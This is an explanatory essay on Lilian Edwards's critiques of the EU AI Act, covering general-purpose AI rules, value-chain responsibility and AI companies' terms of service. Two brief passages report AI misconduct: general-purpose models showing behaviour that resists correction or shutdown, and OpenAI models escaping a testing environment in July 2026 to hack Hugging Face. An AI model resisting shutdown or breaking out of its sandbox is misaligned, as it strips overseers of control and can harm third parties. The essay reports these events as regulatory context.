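# Lilian Edwards on the EU AI Act: the negotiations, general-purpose AI and the final text

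## What is the EU AI Act, and what had Lilian Edwards objected to before 2023?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for a longer list of uses that can do serious harm, such as hiring and credit scoring, and places few or no requirements on the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

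Lilian Edwards is a scholar of internet law who has held chairs at Southampton, Sheffield, Strathclyde and Newcastle. She is now emerita professor at Newcastle and director of a consultancy, according to the Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025). In 2021-22 she worked part-time on secondment at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research institute, where she led work on the future of global AI regulation and wrote a detailed critique of the draft Act.

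### How the Act works

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, based the Act's design on product safety law. Since 2008 a scheme called the New Legislative Framework has governed goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Before selling a product, the manufacturer checks it against legal requirements and attaches the CE mark, and the product can then be sold anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities look for dangerous goods and can order them off the market. Recital 9 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), ties the rules for high-risk AI to this framework.

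The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices, which grew from four in the draft to nine in the current law. These include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

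Most of the Act concerns the next level, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that older safety laws already cover, or because its intended purpose falls under one of eight headings in an annex: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The purpose matters more here than the technology. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider gives in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Below the high-risk level, chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and spam filters and video games carry no mandatory duties.

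Edwards (2022) described the duties of a provider of a high-risk system in *The EU AI Act*, her April 2022 guide to the draft. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must check its training data for relevance and bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it, interpret its output and override it. It must also show that the system meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. An outside body has to take part only for certain biometric systems and for products that already needed outside inspection under older laws. Providers may show compliance in their own way, but Edwards expected nearly all of them to follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies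 write, because the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents to the national authority.

The Act places duties mainly on two parties. The provider develops the system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which the draft called the "user", uses the system in its work. In an example from Edwards, a company buys automated hiring software from the vendor HireVue. HireVue is the provider and the company is the deployer. The job applicant is neither, and the draft had no word for that person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, assigns responsibility differently. Under the GDPR, the hiring company would be the "controller" and carry the main duties.

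Edwards told the Solicitors Journal in 2025 that the Act's mandatory rules don't cover social media, algorithmic advertising or search, although people often think it regulates AI as a whole.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. To become law, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to its *Timeline*. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on one text, began that evening, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. They ended in a deal on 9 December 2023, after a three-day final session. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the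 Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act's rules apply in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose AI models in August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Late standards were one reason for the delay, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. The high-risk requirements, which drew most of Edwards's criticism, have therefore not yet taken effect.

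### The critique of March 2022

Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion: Four problems and four solutions*, welcomed the Act in principle as the first comprehensive attempt anywhere to regulate AI from the standpoint of fundamental rights, and called it "an excellent starting point". She criticised the Commission's draft of April 2021 and the changes the Council had proposed by the time she wrote. She wrote partly for readers outside Europe, because other countries might copy the Act and would be free of the treaty limits and inherited product rules that had shaped it. Her four objections were that the draft treated AI as a finished product from one maker, gave no rights to the people AI affects, listed risk categories without giving reasons for them, and did not require anyone to assess the effect of AI systems in general on fundamental rights.

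Edwards objected that "AI is not a dishwasher". A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, so it makes sense to put the legal duties on the manufacturer at the start. An AI system, however, can change after sale as it meets new data and new uses. Often one firm supplies the data, another the model and a third the finished service. The system may serve purposes that its first developer never considered, or be one function among many inside a platform such as Facebook. Edwards pointed to UK disputes over the facial recognition Uber used to verify drivers' identity. Whether such a check discriminates against workers of colour depends on how a company builds it into its procedures as well as on how the supplier made it.

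Under the draft, deployers had only a small role until they made a "substantial modification" to a system, meaning a change that affected its compliance or its intended purpose. A company that buys software off the shelf will seldom think it has made one. Yet some of the Act's requirements depend on that company. A provider can design a hiring system so that a person can overrule it, but only the employer can assign a competent person to oversee it and give them the time to do so.

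Edwards wanted the providers and deployers of general-purpose AI to share responsibility according to who had the legal or practical power to change the system, much as courts applying the GDPR had begun to divide duties among several controllers. She also wanted deployers who put such a system to a high-risk use to have a right of access to training or testing data. She complained that the Council's draft Article 52a shifted the burden to the deployer alone. Edwards admitted that it is "extremely hard" to assign duties to identifiable parties when so many firms are involved in such complex ways. Her objection is strong as a diagnosis, but her paper does not work out who should have which duties, which left most of the difficult work to the drafters.

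Edwards also objected that the draft, because of its origin in product safety law, gave no role to the people AI systems help make decisions about, such as applicants, claimants and suspects. Product law treats them only as objects of protection. Providers did not have to consult them before certifying a system, and affected people had no say when what Edwards called "unelected industry-dominated technical bodies" turned the law's requirements into standards. If a system wronged them, they could not complain under the Act. The draft relied instead on deployers to report faults, which Edwards thought they had little incentive to do. She contrasted this with the GDPR, where complaints from individuals and activists had done as much as regulators to bring about enforcement.

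She proposed that affected people have a say when providers certify high-risk systems and when standards bodies write the standards, either directly, for example through standing citizens' juries, or through properly funded civil society groups. She also wanted them to be able to complain about any AI system, high-risk or not, to a national regulator or a new EU ombudsman. The ombudsman would group complaints from different countries, look for patterns and pass on the serious ones for priority action. Under the draft Act, if a hiring system rejected an applicant because of poor training data, the applicant could not have complained that the provider had broken the Act's rules on data. People already had rights under other laws, and recital 9 of the final text preserves remedies under data protection, consumer and employment law, but those laws don't enforce the Act's own duties.

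In her April guide, Edwards observed that the Act, which officials and journalists usually describe as "risk-based", has one heavily regulated category with a few bans above it and a few labelling duties below, rather than a sliding scale of risk. She also objected that the draft listed the uses in each category without giving criteria for choosing them. In the March paper she called the lists "political compromises at one point in time". She cited the Council's text of November 2021, which added insurance and digital infrastructure to the high-risk list with little explanation but left out emotion recognition, which many regard as unscientific. Article 7 of the draft did contain criteria for the Commission to add new uses under the existing headings, but it would be hard to argue that a new use belonged on the list if nobody could say why the existing ones were there.

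Edwards therefore wanted to adapt the criteria in Article 7 and use them to classify systems from the outset. Providers would apply the criteria, ideally with certification by a third party, and a court or regulator could review the classification. Edwards reported that the Commission saw fixed lists as a strength because they create certainty, since a provider only has to check whether its system is on the list instead of judging how risky it is. She granted much of this, acknowledging that companies classifying their own products might game the criteria or be too optimistic, and that an outside audit would take time and money. She also allowed that a law founded on the EU's internal market might need lists drawn up in advance. The Commission's reply is a good argument against letting providers classify their own systems, but a weaker one against her underlying complaint, because lawmakers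 could publish their criteria and still fix the list themselves without reducing certainty for providers.

Her last objection was that the draft did too little to protect fundamental rights, although this was its stated purpose. By her count, it mentioned risks to those rights 80 times, but it did not require a general assessment of an AI system's possible effects on them before release. The closest equivalent was the requirements for high-risk systems, but Edwards found that only three of those articles referred to fundamental rights, mostly in passing. They did not mention freedom of thought or due process, and they contained little about harm to groups, although algorithms can sort people into new groups that discrimination law does not recognise. The requirements also did not cover systems that consumers encounter every day, such as search engines and content moderation.

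She considered this a step backwards from the GDPR because, she argued, all machine-learning systems that process personal data already needed a data protection impact assessment. This overstates the requirement, which she described more accurately elsewhere in the same paper as a duty for certain types of high-risk processing.

Edwards's remedy was an impact assessment before release, covering groups, society and the environment as well as individual rights. It would examine whether the system works and whether anyone needs it, include the views of affected people, and be open to the public. Edwards did not trust self-assessment alone to produce safe systems and wanted accredited outsiders to check the results, unless strong audits after release could do the same job. As an incentive, she suggested linking a company's liability for harm to how diligently it had carried out the assessment.

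This was her most ambitious proposal and the one she was most hesitant about. Assessing every AI system in advance would create uncertainty for investors and developers. It would also be expensive, especially for deployers, and outside certification would add to the cost. "An impact assessment of adding an impact assessment might need to be done", Edwards remarked. Narrowing the Act's broad definition of AI could reduce the burden, but she noted civil society groups' objection that cruder software can also do serious harm. Dutch courts, for example, had stopped SyRI, a welfare-fraud system that used no advanced machine learning.

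Edwards also worried about duplication, because a provider might have to classify its system, assess its impact, certify it against the high-risk requirements and perhaps carry out a data protection assessment. She conceded that the combination could look "over-burdened and potentially repetitive". She answered that the steps overlap, so a provider could reuse work from one in the next, and that an early warning would let a developer redesign a system before spending money on its launch. She gave no figures for the costs or the savings.

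Edwards thought major structural changes to the Act were politically unlikely because the Commission and the Council had already put so much work into the text. Her full scheme would have required "tearing up" the chapter on high-risk systems. She wrote that it was probably too late for the EU to make such changes, though not for other countries. In April 2022 she expected the Act to pass in the first half of 2023. The negotiations took about a year longer, and lawmakers made one large structural addition during them, the chapter on general-purpose AI models.

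## How did Edwards judge the rules for general-purpose AI, and did they meet the objection?

The chapter on general-purpose AI models fills a gap in the Act's original design. A system counts as high-risk because of the purpose its provider declares, but the developer of a general-purpose model declares no particular purpose. Edwards gave the example of a facial recognition system that its developer could sell both to control entry to prisons and to track customers for advertising. Nobody can assess the risk of such a system without knowing its use. Her main example was large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which other companies were already building into their own services in March 2022. She warned that these models could introduce errors and discrimination, yet might largely escape the Act because the companies building on them decided what to use them for.

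### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

The Council first tried to exempt the developers. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the recital's reasoning that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" as the Act uses the term, so selling one should not trigger any duties. Anyone who used the system for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

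Edwards approved of part of this, since a company that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that it had not substantially modified the system. But the company almost certainly could not see the training or testing data, and it could not make its supplier change the model unless a contract gave it that right, which she thought highly unlikely. Article 52a also freed suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from responsibility, even though they controlled the infrastructure, data and models and had the resources to test them. She therefore demanded joint responsibility and a right of access to the data.

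On 13 May 2022, six weeks after Edwards published her paper, the French presidency replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) described the aim as a better balance between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who build on them. To deal with the missing purpose, it interpreted the "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system as its possible use in a high-risk system. Any general-purpose system that could be used this way would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and security, but not those on logging and human oversight. The provider would assess compliance itself, monitor the system after sale and give companies downstream the information they needed, subject to trade secrets. These duties would apply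 even if the customer fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task).

The French draft made two large exceptions to these requirements, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for providers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider who learned of significant misuse in the market also had to act against it. Even with these exceptions, the draft put more of the high-risk requirements on upstream developers than the final Act does, though it did not give anyone access to training data.

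The Parliament instead separated foundation models, the large trained models themselves, from general-purpose AI systems. Edwards had written in March 2022 that the term "general purpose" badly needed a clearer definition.

### The November 2023 interview and the trilogue dispute

By late 2023 ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. In an interview on the Infosys Knowledge Institute's podcast *AI Interrogator* (2023), Edwards said that legislators had spent years preparing the Act when generative AI arrived and didn't fit it. The Act targeted systems with a high-risk intended use, and the whole point of generative systems, Edwards said, is that "they have no intended use".

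This account is a little unfair to the drafters. The Council had noted the missing purpose in the Slovenian recital a year before ChatGPT's release, and had at first resolved the problem in the developers' favour. Edwards had warned about GPT-3 in a paper eight months before the release.

Edwards nevertheless thought the EU's approach was the best available "at the moment", because it was the most comprehensive one based on law instead of ethical principles. China already had three sets of rules, on generative AI, synthetic content and recommender systems, but they covered only systems operating in China. Her main doubts about the EU's rules were about enforcement, particularly self-assessment by providers.

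The interview appeared on 27 November 2023, when the trilogue was deadlocked over foundation models. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed tiered rules, with basic transparency and documentation duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for those used at scale, according to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. On 9 November, several participants in a Council working group meeting opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* attributed the breakdown mainly to a sudden change of position by Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their national AI companies.

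The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in the applications of AI, not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions for breaking the codes. Article 52a had rested on much the same reasoning, and Edwards's 2022 objection applies here too, since the company that applies a model often has neither the information nor the control to make it safe. On the day the interview came out, negotiators left another technical meeting without progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

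Edwards did not mention the dispute in the interview. She did warn that a soft, self-regulatory approach lets governments look as if they are getting ahead on AI while "not really doing anything very much". But she was criticising unnamed countries "not that far from where I'm sitting", which probably meant the UK.

The December 2023 deal went against the three governments. Developers of models such as GPT-4 would face binding rules "instead of a mere voluntary commitment" (Fox, 2023, *Base model regulation in the AI Act*). Codes kept a smaller role, as a way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties.

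### What the final Act requires of model providers

The final Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is trained on a large amount of data, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products. *Article 53* gives providers of these models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they trained and tested the model, and give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

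The information that providers must give downstream companies comes closest to what Edwards had asked for. It must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture and size, its licence, its acceptable use policies and the technical means needed to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the data it used for training, testing and validation, and how it selected and prepared that data. It does not have to hand over any of the data, and it may protect trade secrets.

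The copyright duties bear on a dispute Edwards discussed in the interview. She thought European lawyers would often see the copying of works for training as a clear case, but gave artists little chance of proving that a model's output derives from their particular work. In the United States, she expected the dispute to come down to fair use, an exception in copyright law. She expected the market to settle the matter through opt-outs, like those that website owners already use to tell Google not to index their pages. But dozens of companies collect training material, and a small artist may not know of any of them. Artists would like one signal that works for all of these companies. Article 53 shifts some of the effort to providers by requiring them to identify and respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology, but it does not create a single signal.

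A second set of duties applies to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and can change the threshold as technology develops. The threshold measures the computation used in training, so it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it doesn't reflect how many people use the model or for what.

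The European Commission says providers of these models must notify it when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act*, lists their other duties as evaluating the model, keeping it secure and reporting serious incidents.

This second tier, the systemic-risk rules, deals with large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including loss of control, whereas Edwards's paper raised concerns about errors and bias that pass from a model into hiring or welfare systems. When asked in 2023 whether AI would kill us all, she answered "No" and said climate change would do so first. She called machine learning "a behavioral facade" that mines human behaviour for patterns and is far from real thinking. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), general-purpose models have since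 gained offensive cyber capabilities, can give meaningful help towards making weapons of mass destruction and have shown behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Model providers can use the 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with these duties until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not follow the code must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission reported that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. The code carries less legal weight than a standard would, because following it creates no presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes this clear. The code also differs from the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed, because a company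 that refuses to sign it must still meet the underlying duties.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, through its AI Office. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 101* of the Act, it can now fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

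The Commission also supervises ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. In an analysis summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface pointed out that the Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how developers build or train models. She concluded that neither it nor the AI Act can replace the other.

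In July 2026, just before the Commission could enforce the rules on models, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach exposed a gap in the rules. Uuk reported that The New York Times had found enforcement unclear in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The AI Office is a central regulator with power over the developers, which is more than Edwards had asked for on this point in 2022, but it is still small. The newspaper put the staff of its safety unit at only about 40 people.

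### Who is responsible along the chain?

The European Commission's *Article 25*, not the rules on models, determines who is responsible for a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model. A deployer or other company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems and requires no substantial modification, as Edwards had wanted.

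The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information. This duty was already in the 2024 text, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows. The July 2026 amendment made it more specific. The original provider must share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Unlike the 2022 French draft, Article 25 does not make this exclusion depend on good faith or on whether the provider has reason to expect misuse.

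Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Edwards had thought providers were unlikely to get such contractual rights without legislation, and the Act makes them compulsory. It does less to ensure that the contracts are fair, because the final text omits the Parliament's proposed Article 28a on unfair terms.

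Edwards gives the example of an academic researcher who puts a new algorithm for training models online for free. A start-up uses it to offer a trained model as a free service. A cloud company builds the model into software that it sells, and a government department buys the software to deliver a public service. The system becomes high-risk only at this last step, for instance if the department uses it to decide who receives welfare benefits. The draft Act did not make clear who had to certify the system. The department might have no access to the model or the data, no technical staff and no right under its licence to change anything, while the first provider could say it had never intended a high-risk use.

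Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides such a chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The researcher is none of these and probably has no obligations under the Act. A training algorithm is not a model, and Article 25 does not require written agreements from people who publish tools or processes under a free and open-source licence.

The start-up's duties depend on its model. If the model is general-purpose, the start-up has the four duties of Article 53, even though it offers the service for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market once it is available in the EU by any means, including a cloud service or a download. If the start-up has only fine-tuned someone else's model, it may not count as the provider of a new one. If its model does one narrow task, the chapter on general-purpose models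 does not apply, and the start-up's main obligation is to agree in writing what help it will give the provider of the high-risk system.

Either the cloud company or the department can end up as the provider of the high-risk system. If the company sells its software as a tool for assessing benefit claims, it is the provider and must certify the system, and the department is only a deployer. If the company sells general-purpose software and the department decides to assess claims with it, the department has changed the purpose and takes over the provider's duties. The company must then help with documents and testing unless it had ruled out high-risk uses, in which case the department would have to meet all those duties with little help. The requirement of a written agreement has no such exception, but a company that forbids a use is unlikely to sign a contract supporting it.

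The final Act therefore settles Edwards's question about who must certify the system, but it assigns the task to one party, whereas she had asked for the provider and the deployer to share responsibility. The Act gives model developers duties of their own, which Article 52a would not have done, but it does not make them jointly responsible for the high-risk systems that others build on their models.

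The Act did not meet her demand for data. A department can learn from the documentation where a model's training data came from, but it cannot search that data to find out why the system rejects more claimants from one district than another. The testing access added in 2026 may be more useful than access to the data, because few deployers could examine the enormous datasets behind large models, while many could run realistic claims through a system and compare the results. However, Article 25 applies to uses such as welfare only from 2 December 2027, and a supplier can avoid giving this access by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

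## What did the Act leave to AI companies' own terms and conditions?

The Act lets a supplier limit its help by ruling out high-risk uses, and it leaves much else to contracts. It does not determine who owns a picture that a model generates, who pays if the picture infringes copyright, or when a provider may ban a user. Companies settle these questions in their terms of service, licences and usage policies, a practice lawyers call private ordering. The Act requires model providers to tell downstream companies their usage policies, but not to make those policies fair.

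Edwards and four co-authors examined AI companies' terms and conditions in early 2023. In *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues called such private ordering "probably the most significant current form of governance of foundation models", because the new AI laws would take years to have an effect. They also published the study as a journal article, *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (2025), and as a handbook chapter, *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2025).

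### The study of 13 services

Between January and March 2023, the researchers collected the terms, privacy policies and some community guidelines of 13 services. Six generated text, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Four generated images, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and three generated audio or video. The sample included large and small providers from several countries, and both open-source and proprietary models. For copyright, they looked at who owned the output, who was liable if it infringed someone's rights, and what the provider did to prevent infringement. They checked the privacy policies again at the end of 2023.

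Eleven of the 13 services gave users ownership of the output, but four of these took back an extensive licence to use it. Lensa, an image app, could reproduce, modify and sublicense what its users made. AI Writer, a text service, had unclear terms. Baidu claimed all rights in its platform, though the researchers thought it probably meant the infrastructure and not the output.

Edwards and colleagues write that every provider made the user liable for copyright infringement, but their table shows this for ten services and lists "N/a" for Bard, DeepL and CLOVA Studio. Some of the ten went further. OpenAI required ChatGPT users to cover any liability it incurred because of their use of the service, and Stable Diffusion's licence capped the provider's liability at $100. Midjourney told users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you".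 No provider acknowledged that infringement might result from its own decision to train a model on copyrighted work.

Eight services took clear steps against infringing output, such as blocking certain prompts or removing material after a complaint. The providers kept the final say on what broke their rules and what the penalty would be. Midjourney told its users, "We are not a democracy". Edwards and colleagues found the rules and sanctions unclear and found few ways for users to contest a decision.

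Nine of the 13 services mentioned the GDPR in their privacy policies, but in early 2023 none explained much about people's rights beyond accessing and erasing their data. OpenAI did not state a legal basis for processing personal data, although the GDPR requires this. It added one, along with a form for erasure requests, straight after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. By the end of the year, 12 services had updated their policies and described more rights, but nine still offered only an email address for complaints and two did not offer even that. The Italian case is a single example, but it suggests that providers improve their terms faster when a regulator can stop them operating.

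The researchers called the study a pilot and its results qualitative, so the counts describe these 13 services and not the industry. Providers kept changing their terms while the team collected them by hand, and the copyright findings are now more than three years old. The team also could not obtain contracts between businesses. It had hoped to include Harvey AI, which builds tools for law firms on OpenAI's models, but Harvey treated its terms as a trade secret.

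This last gap matters for the AI Act because the Act divides responsibility mostly among businesses. Edwards and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that large AI companies have similar power over smaller firms, but they had no contracts to show it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since reached a compatible conclusion about UK law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

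### The "platformisation paradigm"

It is odd that companies would give away the rights to what their expensive models produce. Edwards and colleagues considered whether providers were trading these rights for users' data to train better models. They found this explanation less convincing once providers began to accept that users could probably opt out of such training.

Cifrodelli and Edwards (2024), in *Copyright and Generative AI*, called the arrangement a "Faustian bargain" in which users get the output along with the risk that an artist or publisher will sue. The provider instead earns money from subscriptions and access fees, and Cifrodelli and Edwards expected advertising to follow. OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

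They argued that the bargain "seems the essence of an unfair term", because the risk of infringement comes almost entirely from the training data, which the provider chose and often keeps secret. This goes a little too far, since a user who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character has plainly contributed to any infringement. But the argument is fair for a user who types an innocent prompt and cannot know that the result closely copies someone's work.

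Edwards and colleagues explained the pattern as a "platformisation paradigm", in which model providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as search engines and social media companies do. Around 2000, US and EU law shielded companies from liability for hosting other people's material, provided they removed illegal material once notified. Lawmakers feared that unlimited liability would put hosts out of business, and many people thought it wrong to punish hosts for what others had posted. Most of the model providers in the study likewise accepted complaints and removed content, and many threatened to ban users who broke the rules. Several cited the US copyright statute that protects hosts, as if it protected them too.

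The researchers argued that it should not, because a model provider's own model creates the content rather than passing on someone else's message. The routine also works less well for a model than for a host, because a host can remove a post by deleting it, but a model may produce the same image for the next person who asks.

The study is good evidence of the resemblance to platforms, but weaker evidence that providers adopted this position deliberately. The researchers found much the same clauses across model types, company sizes and countries. They suggested that large companies had reused their existing terms and small ones had copied the style of social media terms. Copying alone could explain the resemblance, although users bear the same risk either way.

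### The gap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Platforms in the EU now have duties as well as protection, so it matters whether the law treats a model provider as a platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that transmit or store other people's content or help users find it. Many of its duties apply to hosts, and online platforms, which are a type of host, have additional duties. The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by a recipient of the service". A chatbot's user provides only the prompt, and the model generates the answer. The company offers access to the model, not storage for prompts. Edwards and colleagues therefore concluded that foundation models as such fall outside the DSA.

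On this reading, a model provider cannot claim a host's legal protection but can get similar protection by contract, without the duties that hosts have in return. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to state its terms and moderation rules clearly and to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when enforcing them. Article 15 requires it to report publicly on its moderation. Online platforms must also let users appeal against moderation decisions, within the company and to an outside body.

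These duties would address most of the moderation problems in the study but would do less about liability. Edwards and colleagues suggested that placing all the risk on users might be incompatible with users' freedom of expression under Article 14. But that article concerns how a company applies its rules to users, not clauses about who pays damages to a copyright owner.

The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila had proposed bringing chatbots under the Act as search engines, since people often use them to search. Very large search engines have extra duties under the Act whether or not they host anything. Edwards and colleagues called this an "ingenious idea" but objected that it leaves out models that generate art or code, as well as models with too few users to count as very large. They added that language models built into Bing and Google Search were already covered, because both search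 engines were.

The Commission has since treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under that Act, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The service had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being.

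Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT did not offer web search when Edwards and colleagues collected its terms, so the product has changed more than the law. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024, two years before the designation. Edwards and colleagues' point about small models was therefore weaker than it looked, because a search engine of any size has some duties under the DSA.

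Their other objection still holds, because the ChatGPT decision imposes no duties on providers of image generators that do not search the web. Even ChatGPT's position is partly unsettled, since many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to the search engine. They also expect independent researchers to benefit, since the Act will give them access to data for studying the service's risks. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not a platform, so users whom OpenAI bans do not gain the right to appeal that platform users have.

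In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act to give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising the providers of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. The Commission can therefore examine ChatGPT under both laws, but neither specifies how OpenAI should divide liability between itself and its users.

### Unfair terms between businesses

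The Parliament's draft of the AI Act included an article on unfair contract terms, Article 28a, which Edwards and colleagues wrote "seems sadly to have slipped out of the final draft". They described it as a rule about terms that providers of general-purpose AI impose on small firms. The Parliament's June 2023 text on EUR-Lex applied to terms that any enterprise, not just providers of general-purpose AI, imposed on a start-up or a small or medium-sized company, but only if the contract concerned tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk AI system.

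An unfair term would not have bound the smaller company. A term was unfair if, for example, it created a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, or passed AI Act fines from one party to the other. The article also barred a supplier outright from excluding its liability for gross negligence, or from reserving for itself the right to decide whether its documentation complied with the contract.

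A start-up building a hiring tool on a large company's model could have ignored a clause in which the supplier refused all responsibility for gross negligence, but only if the supplier had imposed that clause. The article treated a term as imposed only if the smaller party had tried to change it and failed. The supplier then had to prove that it had not imposed the term. A start-up that clicked "accept" on standard terms without trying to negotiate might have had no protection.

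Article 28a would also not have helped consumers, large companies or the government department in Edwards's example of a welfare system, and it would have left the consumer terms in the study unchanged. But its loss matters for small companies that build high-risk systems.

The final Act only allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for the written agreements that Article 25 requires. The Parliament's draft already contained non-binding model terms alongside Article 28a's binding ban on unfair terms, but lawmakers dropped the ban. The draft's model terms were meant to balance rights and obligations according to each party's level of control, which is close to how Edwards had wanted to divide responsibility in 2022.

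The 2026 amendment did not restore the ban. Model contract terms can show a start-up what to ask for and save it some legal fees, but a supplier strong enough to dictate its own contract can ignore them.

### The remedies Edwards and her co-authors proposed

Edwards and colleagues wanted the EU to amend the Digital Services Act "as soon as possible" to cover foundation models. The ChatGPT designation has made this less urgent for the best-known service, but users of image and video generators would still need an amendment to get clear rules and a right of appeal.

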